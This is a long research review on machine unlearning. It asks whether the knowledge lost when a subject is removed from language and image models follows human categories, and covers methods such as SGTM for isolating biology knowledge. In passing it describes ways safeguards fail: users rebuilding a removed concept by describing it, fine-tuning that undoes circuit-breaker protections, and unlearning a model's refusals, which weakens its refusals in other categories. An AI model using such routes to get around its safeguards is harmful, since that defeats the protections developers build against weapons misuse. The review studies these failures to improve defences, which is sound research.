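Even a perfect reference model can acquire a concept without further training if a user explains it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use this to argue that unlearning can't keep a model from producing forbidden content. In their example, a model has three concepts built from simpler features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If tigers are forbidden and the developer retrains the model without them, the model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for the permitted concepts, so a user can describe a big, striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it.

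Removing the features as well would prevent this, but the model would then lose the concept of a zebra too. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. No unlearning method can solve the problem, because at best it leaves the model as if it had never learned the concept.

If a model did rebuild "tiger" in this way, it would have the parts people use to define a tiger and combine them as people do. The developer's failure would then be evidence that the model's knowledge follows human concepts.

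The example is an illustration, not an experiment, so we can't tell from it how often this happens with real models. Most concepts don't reduce to a short list of features. The user also has to know the definition already, and someone who asks for help with a weapon usually lacks the details that the prompt would have to contain.

The open-book evaluation in *Deep Ignorance* comes closest to testing the argument. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so they understood the language of a subject that the researchers had tried to filter out of their training data. But each abstract contained the answer, and the researchers had chosen questions that a non-expert could easily answer by reading it. The result shows that the models could read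 about biological threats, but it doesn't show that they could reconstruct the missing knowledge. A harder test would supply only definitions and ask for consequences that the prompt doesn't state.

Models with Circuit Breakers often failed the open-book questions, even though the abstracts they were given contained the answers. A reference model that was never trained on the material could have answered from the abstract, so by that standard these models forgot too much. But a developer worried about weapons would want them to fail these questions. The protection disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on biological-threat papers and then supplied the abstracts. None of their models withstood this attack.

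## Does the collateral damage follow human categories?

Unlearning one subject usually damages knowledge of others. If a network divides knowledge roughly as people do, people should be able to predict which ones. The damage might be greater for facts that seem closer to the removed subject. Or it might affect everything in a human category and nothing outside it, however closely related. But it might also follow something people wouldn't call a subject, such as a word, the form of a question, or which facts shared a paragraph in the training text.

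### Two early results

When Li and colleagues removed hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, its virology score fell sharply but its college biology score did not. The researchers wanted to separate hazardous virology from the rest of the subject. They wrote the WMDP questions mainly about offensive knowledge, because defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols has legitimate uses. But the model also lost ordinary exam virology, so the damage followed the subject more than the hazard. It's harder to tell whether the damage faded gradually with distance from weapons research or stopped at the edge of virology, because college biology is far enough away to survive in either case. Scores on subjects in between, such as immunology, would help to settle this.

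In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used gradient difference to remove what it had learned about ten of them. They tested the model on three subjects increasingly distant from those ten: the other 190 invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. One of their measures, ROUGE, is roughly the share of the correct answer's wording that appears in the model's answer. As this score fell for the ten authors, it also fell sharply for the other invented authors. It fell less for real authors and hardly changed for world facts.

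This order matches how similar people would judge the groups to be, but it also matches the order in which the model learned about them. The model learned about all 200 invented authors in the same short round of fine-tuning, from text that GPT-4 wrote to a single template. It had learned about real authors and the world much earlier. Removing ten authors may have undone part of the later training. Knowledge of the other invented authors degraded most, even though they were the only group that gradient difference was meant to protect. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add invented facts about something else, such as bridges, to the same fine-tuning and check whether the model loses those facts as much as it loses facts about the other invented authors.

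The result for real authors also depends on the measure. The model's ROUGE score on questions about them fell, but the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones did not. The model may have retained the facts but become worse at generating the answers.

### When the method reverses the pattern

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* looks inside the forgotten subject and asks which of its facts survive. The researchers expected that facts with many connections to other facts would be the hardest to remove. To measure connections, they drew a graph of the names in all seven Harry Potter books and linked names that appear in the same chapters. They drew another from Wikipedia articles about the US senators of 2000 to 2010. They then scored each test question by the names in it:

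$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the name $n$ appears in question $x$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between that name and the nearest of a few central ones. A question that mentions one central character and one character a single link away scores $1 + 0.85 = 1.85$. The score therefore depends only on the question's wording and the source texts, not on anything inside the model. The printed formula may be incomplete. It can't give a question a higher score than the number of name mentions in it, yet the paper reports a Harry Potter prompt whose score rose to 71.2 when the researchers changed its framing.

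They asked four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters 300 questions per subject, each framed in four ways. They tested each model before unlearning and after each of two unlearning methods. The method they call WHP retrains the model to continue the forget texts with generic alternatives. GA+KL uses gradient ascent on the forget set, with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

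| | Correlation between score and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often. WHP weakened this relationship, and GA+KL reversed it for every model and both subjects. None of the correlations is strong. The score accounts for 15% to 26% of the variation in recall (the squared correlation) before unlearning and 2% to 6% after GA+KL.

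The pattern reversed even though both methods started from the same models and the researchers used the same questions and scores. If the network's organization alone determined which facts were easy to remove, both methods should have tended to spare the same ones. A researcher who had tried only GA+KL could have concluded that this network loses its best-connected facts first, while one who had tried only WHP would have concluded the opposite. Results from a single method could also mislead about damage outside the forget set, although this study didn't measure it.

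The paper attributes the reversal to shared weights. A well-connected fact depends on weights that many other forgotten facts also use, so gradient ascent on any of them damages it, whereas WHP leaves those weights mostly unchanged. To test for a causal effect, the researchers reworded 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring questions per subject, adding or removing names while keeping the meaning. For instance, they replaced "the legislation" with the name of the bill.

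| | Correct after WHP | Correct after GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Names added to low-scoring questions | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Names removed from high-scoring questions | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

They regard this as their central evidence that unlearning acts on the underlying knowledge and not just on the output. The last figure seems to show the opposite. Rewording a question doesn't change any weights, so a model that gets 62% of the questions right once some names are removed from them must still have many of those facts. A better explanation may be an inhibitor like the one Qian and colleagues proposed, which suppresses answers when the input resembles the forget set. Adding names from the forget set would strengthen the resemblance.

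Some other results don't fit a simple reversal. Before the rewording, GA+KL models answered 37% of the high-scoring questions and 13% of the low-scoring ones, the opposite of what a negative correlation suggests. Questions framed as coming from an authority figure had the highest average score, and this framing raised recall in every GA+KL model, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The correlation is still negative within each style of framing, so its sign seems to depend on which questions are compared.

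### Facts that share a paragraph

Collateral damage might also follow the way facts are grouped in the training text. A biography might mention somebody's birthplace, job and children in one paragraph, and a developer might want to remove only the birthplace. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same invented facts from differently arranged texts to test how the grouping affects removal. Their main dataset has 862 facts about 100 invented people.

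In one arrangement, each fact had its own short text. In another, a paragraph about each person wove all the facts together, as in "Richard Perry, born in 1956 in Maryland, works as an airline pilot." A third also used one paragraph per person but gave each fact its own sentence. Wu and colleagues then removed 100 random facts, so most people lost only one or two. In a separate test on the woven paragraphs, they removed everything about ten people.

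They used gradient ascent and a method called task vectors, which trains a copy of the model to overfit the forget texts and then subtracts the resulting change in weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta)$$

A larger $\alpha$ removes more. For each method, the researchers gradually increased the strength and plotted how much retained knowledge survived against how much target knowledge was left. The area under this curve is 0.5 if both disappear at the same rate, and higher if the target knowledge disappears faster. The tests used wordings the model had not seen in training or unlearning, so the results don't just reflect the loss of particular sentences.

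| Training text | Facts removed | Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent | Llama 2 7B, task vectors | Gemma 2 2B, gradient ascent | Gemma 2 2B, task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text per fact | Scattered | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Woven paragraphs | Scattered | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Woven paragraphs | Whole people | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Paragraphs with one fact per sentence | Scattered | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

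When the facts were woven together in paragraphs, trying to remove scattered facts was nearly useless because the models lost the neighbouring facts about as fast. The same facts could be removed much more selectively when each had its own text or sentence. A person who learned these facts would probably consider them equally related in either format, so similarity as people judge it can't explain the difference.

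When a model learned from paragraphs that wove facts together, removing whole people worked better than removing scattered facts. This could be because a person is a natural unit for the model, or because the forget set matched the paragraphs. The results can't distinguish these explanations, because each paragraph was about exactly one person. But removing whole people was less selective than removing scattered facts from a model that had learned each fact in its own sentence, which counts against the idea that a person was the easiest unit to remove. Separating the two explanations would require removing whole people from a model that learned each fact separately.

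The area also depended on how many wordings each fact appeared in. With gradient ascent on Gemma, it was 0.57 when every fact appeared in one wording, 0.52 when the facts to be removed appeared in three, and 0.69 when the retained facts did. Some of the apparent damage to closely related subjects may therefore be damage to facts that the training text stated in only one wording.

A simpler explanation for part of the paragraph effect is that unlearning often depends on a match between the unlearning text and the training text. Wu and colleagues unlearned each fact using short, separate descriptions, which resembled the training text in the arrangements that worked best. They also taught the facts by fine-tuning. A fact from the main training may appear in thousands of documents alongside different facts, in which case no single paragraph could set the boundary of the damage.

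Even so, facts that often appear together might be hard to separate. People group facts by subject when they write, so articles about viruses mostly contain facts about viruses. In ordinary training data, facts that appear in the same text therefore mostly belong to the same human category, and it will usually be hard to tell which of these two groupings the damage follows.

### Sixteen degrees of closeness

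A finer test of grading needs many subjects at different distances from the forget set. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) removed facts about four topics, including the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, and sorted other questions into 16 tiers by closeness to the removed facts. For Challenger, tier 0 covers other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Nearby tiers cover subjects like the Columbia disaster, and distant ones cover other accidents and space missions. A language model drafted the tiers and people checked them, so the tiers only partly reflect human judgement of closeness.

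The researchers also wrote questions that resemble those in the forget set but cover other subjects. Some have the same form, such as "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?" Others share a word, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean.

In one experiment, Peleg and colleagues unlearned Challenger from Llama 3.2 3B with a simple training set, whose retain questions came from tiers 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out questions. PDU and JensUn are recent methods that balance forgetting against retention, and JensUn++ is their own version of JensUn, which trains the model to refuse.

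| Questions | Original | Gradient difference | NPO | PDU | RMU | JensUn | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shuttle (tier 0) | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tiers 1–5 | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 24.0 | 37.6 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Tiers 6–15 | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 44.8 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Same question form | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Shared word | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 70.0 |
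| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 |

Every method did the most damage to tier 0, but the pattern beyond it varied by method. With NPO, the damage faded most clearly with distance. The model lost about 40% of its original accuracy in tiers 1 to 5, 20% in the more distant tiers, and almost none on general knowledge. With gradient difference, it lost about 60% in both groups of tiers. RMU, JensUn and JensUn++ wiped out the model's knowledge of the shuttle and did little harm to the other tiers. That boundary looks sharp, but it doesn't match human categories, because a person can easily forget a disaster and still know when the shuttle first flew.

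The damage to questions about unrelated subjects is harder to reconcile with human judgments of similarity. PDU removed 44% of the original accuracy on questions that shared only their form with the forget questions, compared with 33% in tiers 1 to 5. JensUn removed a third of the accuracy on these questions and none in tiers 1 to 5. People would expect a model to forget other space disasters before it forgot Usain Bolt's times. The comparison is uneven because the retain set protected tiers 1 to 5, but it didn't protect the more distant tiers, and JensUn hardly damaged those either.

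RMU seems to have removed the name "Challenger". Peleg and colleagues found that it reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to "challenger" in lower case. When a question named the disaster, the RMU model revealed only 4% of the facts. Adding indirect questions, such as one about "the disaster of January 1986", raised this to 80%. When they gave the model a fact and asked which event it belonged to, it revealed all of them. The name therefore accounts for much of what RMU removed by mistake and much of what it failed to remove. This result covers one small model and one topic, but it suggests that a method can appear to remove a concept when it has targeted a word.

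Peleg and colleagues then trained with a fuller dataset that included questions about the shuttle, questions with the same form and questions with shared words. With gradient difference, average accuracy on all retained questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, close to the original 51.1%, so most of the earlier damage was evidently avoidable. With NPO, the average hardly changed, but the model forgot far more of the target facts. RMU still failed to remove them.

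Some of the effect of closeness remained after the better training. In another experiment, the researchers used five methods to remove all four topics from the model in turn. The retain set included half of the tier 0 questions, while the training data included nothing from tiers 11 to 15. Tier 0 still lost the most accuracy under every method, dropping by 12% to 61% of the original level, compared with 1% to 21% for tiers 11 to 15. A second model, Ministral 3B, showed a similar pattern, except that NPO damaged tiers 1 to 10 about as much as tier 0.

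This is the best evidence here that related knowledge is harder to preserve. But the questions in tier 0 tend to name the same people or things as the forget set, so the damage could come from the shared names rather than the related subject. Asking about the shuttle's first flight without using the word "Challenger" would help separate these two explanations.

### Comparing every pair

All of these studies choose in advance which knowledge counts as close. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, avoid this for image generators by testing every pair. They took 100 famous people, 100 dog breeds and 100 kinds of scene. Using each of three methods, they removed every item from Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately, which produced 900 edited models, and had each model draw all 100 items in the group. The damage that removing item $a$ does to item $b$ is

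$$m(a, b) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big[q_s(b,\ \text{original}) - q_s(b,\ \text{model without } a)\big]$$

where $q_s$ is the quality of the picture drawn from random starting point $s$, and $S$ is the number of starting points. Researchers can then compare this with the similarity of $a$ and $b$.

The design has two advantages over most earlier work on image generators. No item may contain another, so losing mares when horses are removed can't be counted as collateral damage. Testing every pair also shows whether damage is one-sided. If removing $a$ damages $b$ but removing $b$ leaves $a$ intact, a symmetric measure of similarity can't explain the difference.

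Benitez Pereira and colleagues give three examples of the damage. Removing George W. Bush damaged pictures of Tony Blair but not of Arnold Schwarzenegger. Removing the Griffon Bruxellois damaged pictures of the Affenpinscher, another small dog with a rough coat, but not of the Australian Cattle Dog. Removing one kind of waterfall damaged pictures of another kind but not of an indoor basketball court.

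These examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. The politicians also show that people can judge similarity in more than one way. Blair resembles Bush as a head of government of the same period, but Schwarzenegger shares Bush's nationality and party. The same damage could therefore count as following a human category or crossing one, depending on which attribute a researcher picked.

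Benitez Pereira and colleagues therefore measure similarity in four ways. They compare the items' names using a text encoder, their pictures using an image encoder, the activations inside the generator, and the attributes recorded for each item, such as a person's profession. None of these measures uses people's judgments of how similar two items seem, though the attributes come closest. They report that the damage isn't random, but they aim only to describe its patterns and leave the causes to others.

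For the people and scenes, the researchers mistakenly generated the pictures before and after removal from different random starting points, so ordinary variation between pictures adds noise to the measured damage. They corrected this for the dog breeds, but the breeds were also the only group for which they didn't adjust the three methods to forget about the same amount. A difference between methods there could therefore mean only that one removed more.

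### Unlearning a refusal

Collateral damage can also affect a model's behaviour. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model made to unlearn its refusal of one kind of harmful request still refuses others. They tested two categories, cybersecurity and a broad one called safety, in a Mistral and a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters each.

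Unlearning refusals about cybersecurity mainly affected the safety category. In Mistral, safety refusals fell from 94% to 64%, while refusals of prompts about bias hardly changed. Unlearning refusals about safety had much wider effects. Mistral's refusals of bias prompts fell from 96.5% to 39.5%, and its refusals about cybersecurity fell from 67% to 10%. The cybersecurity drop was proportionally larger than the drop in safety refusals, which fell from 94% to 37%.

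The damage is one-sided, and in this case greater outside the target category than inside it. One possible reason is that "safety" covers most of what makes a request dangerous, so a cybersecurity request may also be partly a safety request. People drew up these categories for safety policy, and a language model sorted the safety prompts into them, so there is no particular reason to expect the tested model to treat them as separate.

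Before unlearning, the researchers compared the categories' activations in an early layer of Mistral. The direction for cybersecurity overlapped mostly with safety prompts, and the direction for safety overlapped with all the other categories. The damage from unlearning later spread in the same pattern, but with only two removals the match could be a coincidence. If the match holds more widely, researchers could use these overlaps to predict damage without asking people which categories are close.

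Fine-tuning the models to comply produced a broadly similar pattern to unlearning. By the standard set out earlier, damage that recurs across methods is better evidence about the model than damage from one method. However, this damage may be evidence about refusal more than about the subjects. Mushtaq and colleagues cite a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations can control refusal across many kinds of request. A model could keep its knowledge of bias and cybersecurity separate and still use one mechanism to refuse requests about both. Adding examples of refusals in the other categories to the training restored much, but not all, of the lost behaviour.

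### Graded, cut or neither

On this evidence, the damage to other knowledge roughly follows how similar people consider it to what was removed. In several models and with most methods, the closest knowledge is usually damaged most and distant knowledge usually survives. The evidence for finer grading is much weaker. In the Challenger experiment, some methods damaged the distant tiers as much as the near ones. In image generators too, neighbouring concepts were damaged more when they overlapped more with the erased concept, but the choice of method affected the damage more than the overlap did.

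The collateral damage shows little sign of following human categories. In these experiments, the sharpest boundaries between what was forgotten and what was kept ran around a name, a paragraph, or whatever the retain set protected. An unlearning method has only the examples it is given, so when the word "Challenger" appears in the forget set and never in the retain set, the word is the easiest thing to suppress. The model could still have an internal boundary around the Challenger disaster, but the simple training set didn't require the method to find it.

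The rough grading can also be explained without human-like concepts. Facts that people consider close tend to share names, sentence forms and documents. Wu and colleagues changed the damage just by rearranging the text, and Wybitul and colleagues changed it by altering the training procedure but keeping the same articles. Similarity of subject alone therefore doesn't determine the amount of damage.

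Invented facts would allow a direct test. Researchers could train a model on paragraphs that each combine an invented chemistry fact with an invented football result, then remove some of the chemistry facts. If the model lost the football results that shared paragraphs with the removed facts before it lost the other chemistry facts, the damage would follow the training text. If it lost the other chemistry facts first, even though they shared no paragraphs or names with the removed ones, the model would have grouped the facts by subject when its training text did not.

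## Can training give a subject its own place in the network?

Unlearning usually starts from a trained network, in which a subject may share weights with many others. Researchers can also reserve part of the network for the subject before training, steer what the network learns about the subject towards that part, and delete that part afterwards. If this works for biology, a network can store biology separately from other subjects, even if ordinary training doesn't produce that arrangement.

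### Choosing which weights an example can change

In each step of training, the network first makes a prediction, which is called the forward pass. The backward pass then computes gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block parts of the backward pass for chosen examples, so that those examples can change only some of the weights:

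$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is the output of one part of the network, $u$ runs over the parts that use this output, and the tilde marks an altered gradient. If every $\alpha_{vu}$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If the researcher sets $\alpha_{vu}$ to 0 for a particular example, no gradient from that example flows back from $u$ to $v$. The forward pass doesn't change, so the whole network still contributes to every prediction.

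In their simplest demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, to describe each handwritten digit with 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4.

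Routing separated the two groups of digits even though "0 to 4" is not a natural category. It also did so even though the groups have most of their useful features in common, since an autoencoder trained on only one group can rebuild digits from the other quite well.

Researchers added new units to a small language model, routed part of the training to those units, and deleted them at the end. The aim was to remove what the model had learned from children's stories containing words such as "forest" or "tree". When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more than filtering out the labelled stories did, though it also made the model worse at other stories. When all of them were labelled, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain on the removed material.

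### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In their main experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. SGTM treats three kinds of training text differently.

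| Training text | Forward pass | Weights the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | Whole network on | Biology region only |
| A random 10% of the other articles | Biology region off | Everything except the biology region |
| The remaining 90% | Whole network on | All |

Training on the articles in the middle row teaches the rest of the network to work without the biology region. After training, the developer sets every weight in the region to zero.

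The earlier version blocked gradients as they passed backwards through a few layers, which also distorted the updates to weights that the example was supposed to change. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. It also covers every layer, so labelled biology has fewer ways to affect the rest of the network.

### How it compares with filtering

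A developer with labels good enough for routing could instead filter the training data by deleting the labelled articles. Shilov and colleagues tested two filters. The weak one removed only the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on adjacent subjects, such as medicine and chemistry.

To make losses easier to interpret, the researchers converted each one into the amount of computation an ordinary model would need to reach it. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could match the result with 38% less computation. On biology, both filters caused a penalty of about 95%, and SGTM caused a penalty of 99%. The table compares the side effects and resistance to relearning.

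| | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on general knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Penalty on adjacent subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning steps to relearn biology | 325 | 350 | 350 |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained with the same amount of computation on less biology and more of everything else. SGTM slightly reduced general knowledge (Shilov and colleagues also give the reduction as 6%). On the adjacent subjects it came between the two filters, but it removed more biology than either. This is partly because a medical article contains both medicine and biology. The weak filter keeps the whole article and the strict filter discards it, while a model trained with SGTM can learn some of the medicine and store some of the biology in the region that will be deleted.

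The relearning result is more impressive than it first appears, because the 350 steps for SGTM contain 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as much as the original training set. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 50 steps. SGTM's model took about as long as the filtered models used for reference, so it can't have kept much that was useful for relearning biology.

SGTM's slightly worse general knowledge could have slowed its relearning of biology, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match SGTM's general knowledge. SGTM took about as many steps as the weakly filtered model, but its biology loss fell faster at the start. They take this as a sign that the deletion removed some of the biology only superficially.

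SGTM's main advantage over filtering appears when the labels are wrong. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the material to remove, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. Even with only 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM offered a better trade-off than filtering between removing Spanish and keeping English. Its loss on Spanish was close to that of a model that had seen no Spanish, though its English was only about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of training. They also varied how much Spanish the labels missed and how much English they wrongly marked as Spanish. Filtering was just as good at removing Spanish when the labels caught every Spanish story, and SGTM's advantage was greatest when they caught between 40% and 80%.

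But the SGTM model never learned biology very well. Even before the region meant to hold its biology knowledge was deleted, an ordinary model could have matched it on biology with 85% less computation. Deleting the region raised that figure to 99%. So the model had never acquired a good part of the knowledge that the deletion seemed to remove, presumably because labelled biology articles could change so few of its weights.

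Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser setting, in which they enlarged the region and let biology articles change the embeddings and some shared weights in each layer. The penalty on biology was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. This model learned more biology than the one trained under the stricter setting, and it kept more after the region was deleted. It's unclear whether the stricter setting did badly because the region was too small or because learning biology well requires changing weights that other subjects use, since the looser setting relaxed both limits.

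### Does absorption show that the network groups a subject itself?

SGTM copes with missing labels because of absorption, in which routing some labelled examples to a region also draws in related knowledge from unlabelled ones. Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes. In one run they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, which was 20% of the total. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage is therefore

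$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

With filtering, leakage would be 1, because a filtered model learns from every example the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The absolute figures may be too low, because deleting the region can make a model give Spanish words an unrealistically low probability, which raises the loss without removing any knowledge. The researchers corrected for this elsewhere in the paper, but not for these figures.

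When a researcher labels only part of a category, such as Spanish or biology, the region also learns the unlabelled part. Cloud and colleagues explain this absorption without assuming that the network represents the category as one thing. They propose that routing creates useful features in the region, which then help predict related unlabelled text. Because the prediction is already good, the rest of the network has little error left to learn from. They add that absorption may also strengthen the features that cause it.

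A small model shows how far this goes without any concept. Suppose that predicting biology requires a single feature with a total strength of 1. The region supplies $f$ of it and the rest of the network supplies $r$, so the error is $1 - f - r$. A labelled example increases only $f$, in proportion to the error. An unlabelled example increases $f$ and $r$ equally. If both start at zero and a share $q$ of the examples has labels, then $r$ grows $1-q$ times as fast as $f$, and learning stops when they add up to 1:

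$$f = \frac{1}{2-q}, \qquad r = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

With 80% of the examples labelled, only a sixth of the feature ends up outside the region. A filtered model would eventually learn the whole feature from the unlabelled 20%. If the labelled examples come first, $f$ is already close to 1 when the unlabelled ones arrive, and $r$ hardly grows.

One of Cloud and colleagues' comparisons supports this account. They also tried DEMix, which gives the forest stories their own module but runs only one module for each story. Unlabelled forest stories went through the general module, which learned them, so there was no absorption. The stories were as similar to each other as before, so absorption requires more than similarity, and the region also has to take part in predicting the unlabelled text.

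However, in the small model the region supplies its feature, by assumption, whenever the text is about biology and not otherwise. Something in the text must trigger the region, and in most of these experiments the trigger could be very simple. Spanish stories contain Spanish words, and the forest stories form a category only because each contains one of a few words. Absorption in these cases shows that a network can detect a language or a word, which was already known.

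Shilov and colleagues offer more direct evidence by measuring the size of the gradients in a finished SGTM model with the masks turned off. Spanish text produced large gradients mainly in the Spanish region, and English text mainly in the rest of the network. They think this confirms absorption. But they had trained this model with perfect labels, so the region had already been trained on all the Spanish text, and the simpler account predicts the same result. Gradients from early in training, when only a few labelled examples had reached the region, would be better evidence about how absorption begins.

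Labels that are much narrower than the subject make a harder test. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to one region of the network. After deleting the region, they fine-tuned the model briefly on general web text and then on two texts from the WMDP biology forget set. Its loss on other texts from that set was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 for web text. The difference was almost the same when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the deletion also made the model worse at predicting tokens that had not been labelled.

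Immediately after the deletion, however, the loss had risen by 1.69 on the biology texts and by 1.94 on web text, so the deleted region was evidently important for every subject. The larger increase on the biology texts appeared only after repair, and since the repair began with web text, web text was likely to recover more. Routing 20 tokens unrelated to virology and repairing the model in the same way would show how much of the difference is due to virology.

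In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in the activations, then ranked the model's tokens by how strongly each was associated with that number. Variants of "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona, and only then Sacramento and "Los". They count this as evidence that routing one word captures a broader concept. It did capture something broader, but the grouping looks more like words that can appear where "California" does than things a person would associate with the state. Someone asked to list those would probably name its capital before Oregon. Language models also tend to represent the names of states similarly without any routing, so some of the other states may have ranked high because their representations resemble California's.

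The simpler account explains why knowledge stays in the region once it is there, but not which knowledge goes there. That depends on the similarities the network can detect, and the experiments so far don't show whether these follow a subject or just its vocabulary. Researchers could find out by labelling only articles about viruses that infect people, deleting the region, and comparing how much worse the network gets on unlabelled articles about bacteria and about computer viruses. The absorption follows the subject if the larger drop is on bacteria, and the word "virus" if it is on computer viruses.

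### Six models with different amounts of entanglement

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to vary how entangled biology was in their six Wikipedia models, which have the same 254-million-parameter design as Shilov and colleagues' model. They used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each model's training steps, and ordinary training before that. They then applied ordinary unlearning methods to the whole network without specifying where the biology region was, and they never deleted that region.

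To check that the models really differed, they ran 1,024 texts from each domain through every model and averaged each text's activations in the final layer. This gave one cloud of points for biology, one for the adjacent subjects and one for the retain set. They compared the clouds with three measures:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between clouds.
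- The maximum mean discrepancy is the measure that some concept-erasure methods try to bring to zero.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the clouds onto 512 random directions and measures how far points would have to move to turn one cloud into the other.

All three showed biology moving further from both other domains as SGTM increased. The biggest change came between the models with 40% and 60% SGTM, which split the six models into a more entangled group and a less entangled one. The adjacent and retain domains also moved apart, by a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retain set did. Wybitul and colleagues had expected little change there, because SGTM treats these two domains identically. They suspect absorption, because articles on medicine and chemistry contain unlabelled biology.

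The jump between 40% and 60% may come partly from the training schedule. After a short warm-up, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell along a cosine curve. If it ended near zero, the last 20% of steps account for only about 2% of the summed learning rate, the last 40% for 12% and the last 60% for 35%. The models with a little SGTM therefore received it when updates barely changed their weights. Wybitul and colleagues predict that spreading the same number of SGTM steps across all of training would separate biology much more, because of absorption.

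They then applied three unlearning methods to each model: RMU, weighted gradient ascent (WGA) and weight divergence regularization (WDR). WGA makes the model worse at predicting biology, starting with the tokens it predicts most confidently, while training it on the retain set. WDR, Siddiqui and colleagues' method, rewards distance from the original weights. The table compares how much the loss on other text rose in the most entangled model and in the least entangled ones by the time the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

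| Method | Cost on the retain set | Cost on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| WDR | 1.3 times as high, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as high | No clear order |

The WGA result is the most convincing. The six models fell into the same two groups as in the entanglement measurements, and the adjacent subjects followed the same pattern. The effect with WDR may be weak because the method never uses the biology texts and so cannot directly exploit their separation.

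RMU's results are harder to interpret. It did only about a hundredth as much damage to the retain set as WDR, and a factor of four matters less between such small numbers. The model with 20% SGTM also broke the pattern by doing about as well as the least entangled models, although its biology had barely separated. On adjacent subjects, the six models' results largely overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues conclude that there may be an order that they couldn't detect at such small losses.

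SGTM may have changed more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with the same settings as the 100% model here, and it was very weak at biology before the deletion. If the same is true here, the least entangled models also had less biology to forget. Wybitul and colleagues measure each model from its own starting point, but raising the loss by 0.4 may mean something different in a model that learned biology properly than in one that didn't. Comparing models that know the same amount of biology, perhaps trained with the looser version of SGTM, would settle this.

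### Looking for a concept after training

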